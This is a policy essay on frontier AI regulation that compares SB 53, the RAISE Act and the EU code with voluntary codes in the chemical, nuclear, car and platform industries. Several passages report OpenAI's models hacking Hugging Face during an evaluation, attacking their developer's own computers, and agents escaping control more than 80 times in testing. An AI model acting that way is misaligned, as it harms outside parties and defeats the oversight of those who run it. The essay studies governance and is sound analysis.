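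*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge EU leaders to enforce the AI Act and the EU code in full, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. In the penalty condition, they are asking for a higher p.

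### Objections to regulation

Even advocates of AI law worry that it will become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht says nobody knows what controlling the pace of AI would mean in practice, and he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. A legislature can reduce the risk of a law becoming outdated by writing a general duty into the statute and letting an agency update the tests. Anthropic's October draft would have prevented this because it did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

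Flexible powers are also risky because officials can use them arbitrarily. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 the Trump administration restricted advanced models with few rules and little transparency, and that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks. This may explain why Anthropic's draft put so many obstacles to government action in place. Amodei's later proposal would let the government block models, but only through a defined administrative process.

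Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. Ojha warns in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that safety rules can protect incumbents, which can afford lawyers and auditors. A €10 million audit costs 0.05% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but 10% for one with €100 million. Legislators can avoid most of this burden on small companies by regulating only the most capable models, which small companies rarely have the money to train.

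A more serious worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how risks would be measured or who would assess them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Voluntary codes are at least as vulnerable to capture, as Zuckerberg's reported drafting of the 2026 accord shows.

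Regulators may also lack the experts to enforce what legislators pass. AI companies can pay far more than a public agency, and an inspector who cannot tell a sound safety test from a poor one will detect few breaches. The European campaigners seem to share this concern, since they asked for a capacity to verify companies' claims. Embedded evaluators might help if they report to the regulator and don't depend on the company for future work.

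In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment in safety, but a very strict one can reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market. Customers in that market would then lose the product while the developer kept building the same AI system elsewhere. Its departure would therefore do little to protect them if the system escaped the developer's control. A developer's threat to leave is less believable when the market is as large as the EU or the United States.

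Many American policymakers fear that a domestic slowdown would let China take the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that it would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less capable. The size of this effect depends on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from American work. Amodei would add tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. These controls would require separate legislation or government action.

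## The case for codes backed by law

A third group thinks codes and law can work together, because co-regulation can combine developers' knowledge with a regulator's power to punish. The EU code is the main European example. In the United States, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models: California, New York and Illinois. Under California's law, the oldest of the three, each large developer writes its own framework and faces fines for violating it.

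### The enforcement pyramid

The theory behind this position comes mostly from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, who set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from the fact that companies break rules for different reasons. Some misunderstand the rule or are badly organised, while others have calculated that they will get away with it. A regulator who punishes every breach antagonises companies that would have cooperated, and a regulator who only ever persuades gets exploited by the calculating ones. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to begin gently with everyone and get tougher only with companies that don't respond. A typical agency would climb these steps:

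1. Officials explain the rule and try to persuade the company to correct the breach.
2. If that fails, they send a formal warning.
3. They impose a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. They prosecute.
5. They suspend the company's licence, and finally revoke it.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down.

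Persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid works because companies face severe penalties at the top. Suppose a company saves $5 million a year by skipping a test. A warning costs it nothing, and a $1 million fine still leaves it $4 million ahead. But if the next step is an order to withdraw a model that earns $200 million, even a 10% chance of that order means an expected loss of $20 million, and the company does better by running the test when the regulator first asks. The middle steps are important too, because if the regulator can choose only between a trivial fine and a ban, companies may reasonably guess that it will never dare to use the ban.

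The pyramid depends on there being a second chance. It suits a late report or a skipped test better than an irreversible accident, so a regulator of advanced AI would sometimes have to start well above the base.

Ayres and Braithwaite also described enforced self-regulation, in which the state orders each company to write rules suited to its own business. Outside groups can comment on the draft, and the regulator sends it back if it is too weak. The company's own compliance staff, who have some independence from management, check that people follow the rules and must tell the regulator if management overrules them. The regulator mainly audits those staff, which is cheaper than inspecting everything itself. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, as if the legislature had written them.

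The internal teams in the 2026 accord resemble the compliance staff, but the accord does not require a regulator's approval at the start or make a breach an offence. California's law makes a breach an offence but does not require prior approval.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must also review the framework yearly, publish any changes within 30 days, and send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks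 from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also requires a public report for each new model. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it and describe any third-party involvement. The law forbids developers to lie about these risks or about whether they follow their framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

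For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of turnover. The AI Act's ceiling of 3% would be 600 times as much. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but SB 53 has no stronger sanction comparable to an order to withdraw a model, so California has little room to escalate enforcement.

Lawmakers had considered stronger versions of California's AI safety law. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection. This matters because outsiders often cannot see when a company breaches its internal procedures.

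People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how well the state can detect breaches. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and government bodies verify their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's description is closer to the text of the law. California receives summaries and incident reports that the companies write, and it can sue, but SB 53 doesn't require any company to admit an auditor or inspector.

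New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. The amended RAISE Act dropped the ban and cut the fines, but it is stricter than SB 53 on reporting deadlines and repeat offences.

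| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report publicly on new models | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
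| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who is in charge | The attorney general sues; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | The attorney general sues; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |

### The first year of SB 53

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not put in place. OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and said it was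 confident it had complied. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53.

The breach of Hugging Face in July was a harder test of SB 53, which did not apply to it. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reporting duty covers a short list of events, such as deaths, injuries and dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation. The hack by OpenAI's models physically injured nobody and happened during an evaluation. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

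Eleven days later OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined those as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but not an attack by models on their own developer's computers, which also happened at OpenAI in July. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls.

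State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill. The first audits would not have begun until 2026, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environment by July, but the bill would have given someone outside the company the right to do so.

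### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state did not bring the case as a test of SB 53, though SB 53 could still enter it indirectly because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other statutes.

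Under unfair competition law, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public. The company had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but he alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under nuisance law, he argues that the testing endangered the public regardless of what OpenAI had promised. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give details of all the incidents.

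OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and had dealt constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on either side's claims.

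Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those remedies are stronger than SB 53's fines, which may be one reason he chose the older laws. If he wins on the first argument, every voluntary AI code will carry some legal risk in California, even if it contains no penalties, because a company that advertises a precaution and skips it can be liable for deception. However, a lawsuit after the harm is slow, and a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without a standard from legislators or regulators.

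### Do codes delay law or prepare it?

Supporters of codes backed by law usually see voluntary codes as a first draft of legislation, while critics see them as a way to delay it. Safety frameworks are a good case for comparing the two views because they began as company policy and later became statute.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024 the Seoul commitments spread the practice to other developers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and notes that a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices a legal requirement. SB 53 was among the first laws to do so. It requires frameworks to cover largely the same topics as the Seoul commitments, including capability thresholds, precautions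 and internal governance.

The voluntary stage probably made California's SB 53 easier to pass. By 2025, no large developer could plausibly say that writing a framework was impossible, since most had written one. These frameworks also gave legislators a model to copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, recommended the "trust but verify" approach on which SB 53 rests. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) welcomed SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that produces evidence for later policy. The EU's code on disinformation similarly moved from pledge to law.

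But Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already required developers to write safety protocols. The law that Newsom eventually signed left out measures the companies had not volunteered, such as compulsory audits. So the frameworks may have made a law easier to pass while also limiting it to things companies already did. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Newsom's veto of that bill had several causes, though. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to reject it because its concerns were "hypothetical", an argument that does not depend on any voluntary code.

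There is clearer evidence that people use codes as a reason not to legislate. After the 2026 accord, Duball reported that the federal government would stick to self-regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The proposal has some merit because it would save a company from proving the same thing twice, but a testing agreement is voluntary, and California could not have enforced it. These examples show people using codes to argue against laws, but they don't establish that the codes delayed any law that would otherwise have passed.

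Federal politicians have also tried to block state AI laws directly. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. When a similar provision appeared in talks on that year's defence bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). That attempt also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

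Whether overriding state laws would delay regulation depends on what replaces them. The moratorium would have imposed no federal duties, so SB 53's enforceable frameworks would have become voluntary again. A federal law could instead override state rules and impose its own duties, as both the June draft of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would.

The record so far supports a modest version of both views. Codes supplied much of the content of the first state laws, but they also gave opponents of stronger laws an argument. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether a legislature is already working on a law. California's legislature was, and it made a voluntary practice mandatory within about two years of the first framework. Congress has been discussing frontier AI since 2023, but those discussions have produced only the voluntary promises.

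### The incentive to promise less

If the state can punish a company only for breaking its own written promises, the legally safest framework is one that promises very little.

Take a developer deciding whether to write "we will have outsiders test every model before release" or "we may use outside testers where appropriate". Let V be what the firmer sentence earns the company in trust from customers, recruits and officials. Let q be the chance that it will break the promise in a given year, with p and F again standing for the chance of a penalty after a breach and the size of the fine. If everything else is equal, the company writes the firmer sentence only if

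V > q × p × F

With a 20% chance of a breach, a 50% chance that the state proves it and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the right-hand side is $100,000. A company with revenue of billions would hardly notice that, so SB 53's fines are probably too small to make many developers choose vaguer wording. They also do little to make developers keep a costly promise. A $600 million fine would raise the right-hand side to $60 million. That would give the company a strong reason to keep its word, which lowers q, but also a strong reason to delete the promise, which is generally cheaper than running tests. Higher fines therefore make this problem worse unless something stops the company from choosing the weaker wording.

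Companies' safety frameworks were vague well before anyone could fine a company for breaking one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating such a framework under SB 53, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports their point.

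The study gives a baseline, but it cannot show the effect of SB 53's penalties because the law took effect only in 2026. Some companies had already weakened their commitments before then without explaining why. If frameworks have become weaker since the law took effect, the cause could be competition or fear of fines. Separating the two would require comparing changes in large developers' frameworks with changes at companies below California's revenue threshold, and the comparison would be rough because the smaller companies face different competitors.

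The same study suggests that a framework combining the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So a law could require much more than most companies now promise, using only commitments that at least one company has already made.

The usual reply to this objection is that the law should set minimum content. If every framework must contain a particular promise, a company gains nothing by wording it weakly, because a weak version is itself a breach. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator achieves the same result case by case by sending back drafts that are too lenient. But legislators or officials must know enough to set the minimum well, which brings back the worry about outdated rules, and companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do.

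SB 53 lists topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds, protects its model weights and incorporates national and international standards. The developer must address every topic but can say very little about each. According to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the law with a candid account of weak precautions. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish and justify the change, which exposes it to criticism, but the state then enforces the weaker version.

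California has still not settled how much detail a framework needs, and Ziosi treats this as one of the main choices the state must make in applying the law. If officials read the required topics strictly, a framework that only says the company takes thresholds seriously might not count as describing how it sets them. That reading would require a little more detail from companies without a new statute.

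New York's original bill came closer to setting a real minimum. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however little the developer had promised. The amended act relies on a list of topics much like California's, so it has the same gap. The EU code goes further than either state's law because it sets criteria that a signatory's framework must meet. Bonta's nuisance claim would also help to close the gap if it succeeds, because writing a modest framework does not protect a company from liability for endangering the public.

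California may now add some of what SB 53 left out. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December to overhaul the law. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose losses of control, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The shutdown power would add the severe sanction missing from the top of California's enforcement pyramid. In a separate report, Newsom's administration recommended baseline safety standards, which would come closest to supplying the minimum content that SB 53 lacks. Some of the report's proposals had been in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, though he maintains that the veto was right at the time.

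## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

AI companies have signed safety codes only since 2023, so the codes' effects over a decade are still unknown, but other industries have much longer records. Jennifer Nash, who studies trade associations, observes that they impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and officials distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The public and officials see developers of advanced AI in the same way.

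Some of the older codes also allow a better test of whether signing changed what companies did. Only part of the industry signed them, so researchers could compare the signatories with similar companies that stayed out.

### Chemicals

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless firms also hurt careful ones. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

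The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

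King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. US law requires every sizeable plant to report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner has joined a code, which gave them data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
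2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus that estimate.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. In the simpler analysis, the difference was about a ninth of a standard deviation a year and was statistically significant. It was not significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying that the code slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

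The study also compared the years before and after the code began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a comparison with non-members understates what the code achieved. But the change could have had other causes. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

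Large, well-known firms were more likely to join the chemical industry's code, and so were firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch. Membership gave heavy polluters some protection, because after an accident they could argue that they had followed accepted practice. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' codes in 2003 and linked this pattern to weak sanctions, since a code that does not punish offenders tends to attract them. The heavy polluters may have made the chemical industry's code look less effective than it was, whereas the usual worry about AI codes is that careful companies sign and make a useless code look effective.

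Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

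The size of that increase is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee, but only in some analyses. The method also assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. However, neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

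The code's record on accidents is better. Estimates for the same period range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on how researchers correct for which firms join. One possible reason is that an explosion is very expensive for the plant's owner, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. An AI code might likewise do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer than failures that mostly hurt other people.

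After the criticism, the association required every member to be certified by a third party, starting in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that audits alone are unlikely to fix a weak code. The certifiers examined whether a company had a proper management system, which does not by itself prevent pollution.

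### Nuclear power

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US power companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US reactor belongs to it. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives hear how their peers did.

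INPO borrowed much of its approach from the US Navy, which had an excellent record with reactors. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its dealing with workers, managers and senior executives at each company, so bad news is less likely to be held back before it reaches the top.

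Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, judges the US nuclear industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. There is strong evidence that safety improved, but how much of the improvement was due to INPO is a matter of judgement, because every company joined at about the same time, leaving no comparison group, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

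The companies had unusual reasons to take INPO seriously. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Most of the companies were also local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant.

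The NRC could also close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its own findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO relied on persuasion and criticised the management for years without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the company was losing money every day. INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

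### Cars

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry failed.

The average new car sold in the EU emitted about 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 and 154 grams in 2008, which was about 70% of the cut the industry had promised. Some of that would have happened anyway, since fuel was expensive and buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less. The agreement set a target for the whole association but didn't divide it among the members, so each carmaker could hope that the others would make the cuts.

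In 2009 the EU passed a binding law that gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The industry-wide target of 130 grams took full effect in 2015, when actual emissions averaged about 120 grams. Emissions fell by almost 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015, compared with about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement.

The fines were large enough to matter. From 2019 a manufacturer owed €95 for every car it sold, for each gram above its target. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 3 grams would owe €285 million. A company that missed its target was also nearly certain to be caught, because every model had an official emissions figure.

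But the official figures came from laboratory tests, and manufacturers became better at passing them. The gap between a car's laboratory result and its fuel use on the road grew from under 10% in the early 2000s to about 40% by 2015, so the law's advantage over the agreement was smaller than it appears in the official figures. A recession and new national taxes on high-emission cars also helped lower the average. If a law set a binding test score for AI systems, developers could likewise improve their test results more than their systems' behavior in actual use.

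### Online platforms

The EU's code on hate speech began in May 2016, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. To check whether they did, civil-society groups in many EU countries reported content they considered illegal and recorded how the companies responded, and the European Commission published the results.

| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
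|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The removal rate more than doubled in the first 13 months, though the code carried no penalties. Outside testing and published results for each company may have been enough to embarrass the companies into acting. But in 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that repeatedly failed to deal with illegal content, and there is no comparison group to separate the law's effect from the code's. Some of the reported posts may also have been legal, so a higher removal rate is not always better.

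Performance then declined, and by 2022 the companies were reviewing reports about as promptly as they had between the second and third rounds. In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signatories, including X (formerly Twitter), promised to do their best to review at least two-thirds of the testers' reports within 24 hours. This target was slightly above the 2022 result but far below the 90% they had achieved in 2020, when the code had no such legal backing.

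Under the EU's code on disinformation, which started in 2018, companies made promises about issues such as fake accounts and political advertising. At first they mostly reported on their own compliance, in formats that were hard to compare. A stronger version followed in 2022. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, and the code had no penalty for leaving.

X still had duties under the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data and for keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements. The code had covered both subjects.

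The disinformation code became part of the Digital Services Act's system in July 2025. Outside auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can consider the code when it judges whether a platform has reduced the risks it creates. Some companies dropped some of their commitments before the change. Google, for example, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop those on fact-checking. Companies have the same incentive to promise less when they write safety frameworks under California's SB 53.

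### Evidence across many companies

The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found that most of the voluntary environmental agreements it reviewed had met their targets, but only a few had improved the environment significantly more than would have happened anyway. Companies often agree to targets they expect to reach without much extra effort, so meeting them is weak evidence that a code works. The carmakers missed their ambitious target, but their agreement may still have achieved more than many codes that met easy targets.

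Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which suggests that a code may do little to reform the worst companies.

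This can be reconciled with the theory that companies volunteer because they fear a law, since a threat may persuade a company to sign without giving it much reason to do the work afterwards. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky concludes that a regulator's attention matters more than its threats, and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can be "another source of surveillance". Activists can watch a factory chimney more easily than a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

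### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes use outside coercion to discipline members, evaluate compliance impartially and have a forum for changing the rules. The cases above suggest five conditions for a code to work:

- The industry has few members, and they suffer from one another's failures.
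- Outsiders can measure the result that the code is meant to achieve.
- Competent inspectors look at what companies do as well as at their paperwork.
- A company that breaks its promises loses something valuable, such as its insurance.
- A regulator can step in when the industry's own pressure fails.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But no law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. AI developers also compete directly for customers and staff. Under an AI version of INPO, OpenAI engineers would inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, which neither company would welcome. INPO also covers its whole industry because nobody can run a US reactor without a licence, whereas a new or foreign AI developer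 can ignore every code.

Measurement is a bigger problem. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no standard measure comparable to grams of CO2. Test scores are the most obvious option, but developers disagree about which tests matter. A count of incidents in which a company lost control of a model would be more informative. California's complaint gives such a count for OpenAI, but no comparable figures exist for its rivals, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. Supporters of self-regulation should also want compulsory reporting, since they would need the data to show that a code works.

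The inspections promised in the 2026 accord will check only whether controls work as the company intended, which is close to the certification that made no discernible difference in the chemical industry. The companies will also hire the auditors, and a field experiment in India found that auditors under-reported pollution when factories chose and paid them. AI auditors have much less agreed practice to compare a company with than INPO's inspectors, who could draw on decades of reactor experience, including the Navy's. Most people with the right experience to audit AI companies work for the developers.

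None of the main AI codes has a working procedure for expelling a signatory, and expulsion would do little to a company beyond embarrassing it. INPO membership is valuable because a nuclear plant needs it to get insurance. Insurers or large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to deal with companies that fail an independent inspection. Developers have less freedom to punish one another because of antitrust law, which King and Lenox cite as one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure.

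Whether AI meets the last condition depends on the jurisdiction. The EU has the AI Office, but the United States has no federal agency that can shut down an AI developer's operations as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. SB 53's fines are also modest. Short and Toffel's results suggest that even a regulator with strong powers needs to inspect regularly, before anything goes wrong.

The comparison with older industries is weakest on timing. The EU waited 11 years before replacing the carmakers' promise with a law, and later cuts could partly offset the extra CO2 emitted in the meantime. AI models have changed enormously in the three years since the first White House commitments. A government that waited 11 years to evaluate an AI code would be judging it by its effect on models that companies had long since replaced, and an accident serious enough to show that the code was inadequate might be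 impossible to undo.

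## Do companies keep the commitments they sign

Unlike American chemical plants, which must report their toxic emissions, AI developers have no legal duty to report on most of what they have promised governments. Anyone checking whether a company has kept its promises depends mainly on what the company chooses to publish.

That evidence suggests that the largest developers do much of what they promised in 2023, while most of the other signatories have shown little sign of doing so. The record is worse for promises to stop building or releasing a dangerous model, because several companies weakened those promises before they had to act on them.

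### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They looked for evidence on 30 indicators for each of the 16 signatories, making 480 yes-or-no decisions in total. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and test results). They also searched for every indicator with an AI search engine and read the pages it returned.

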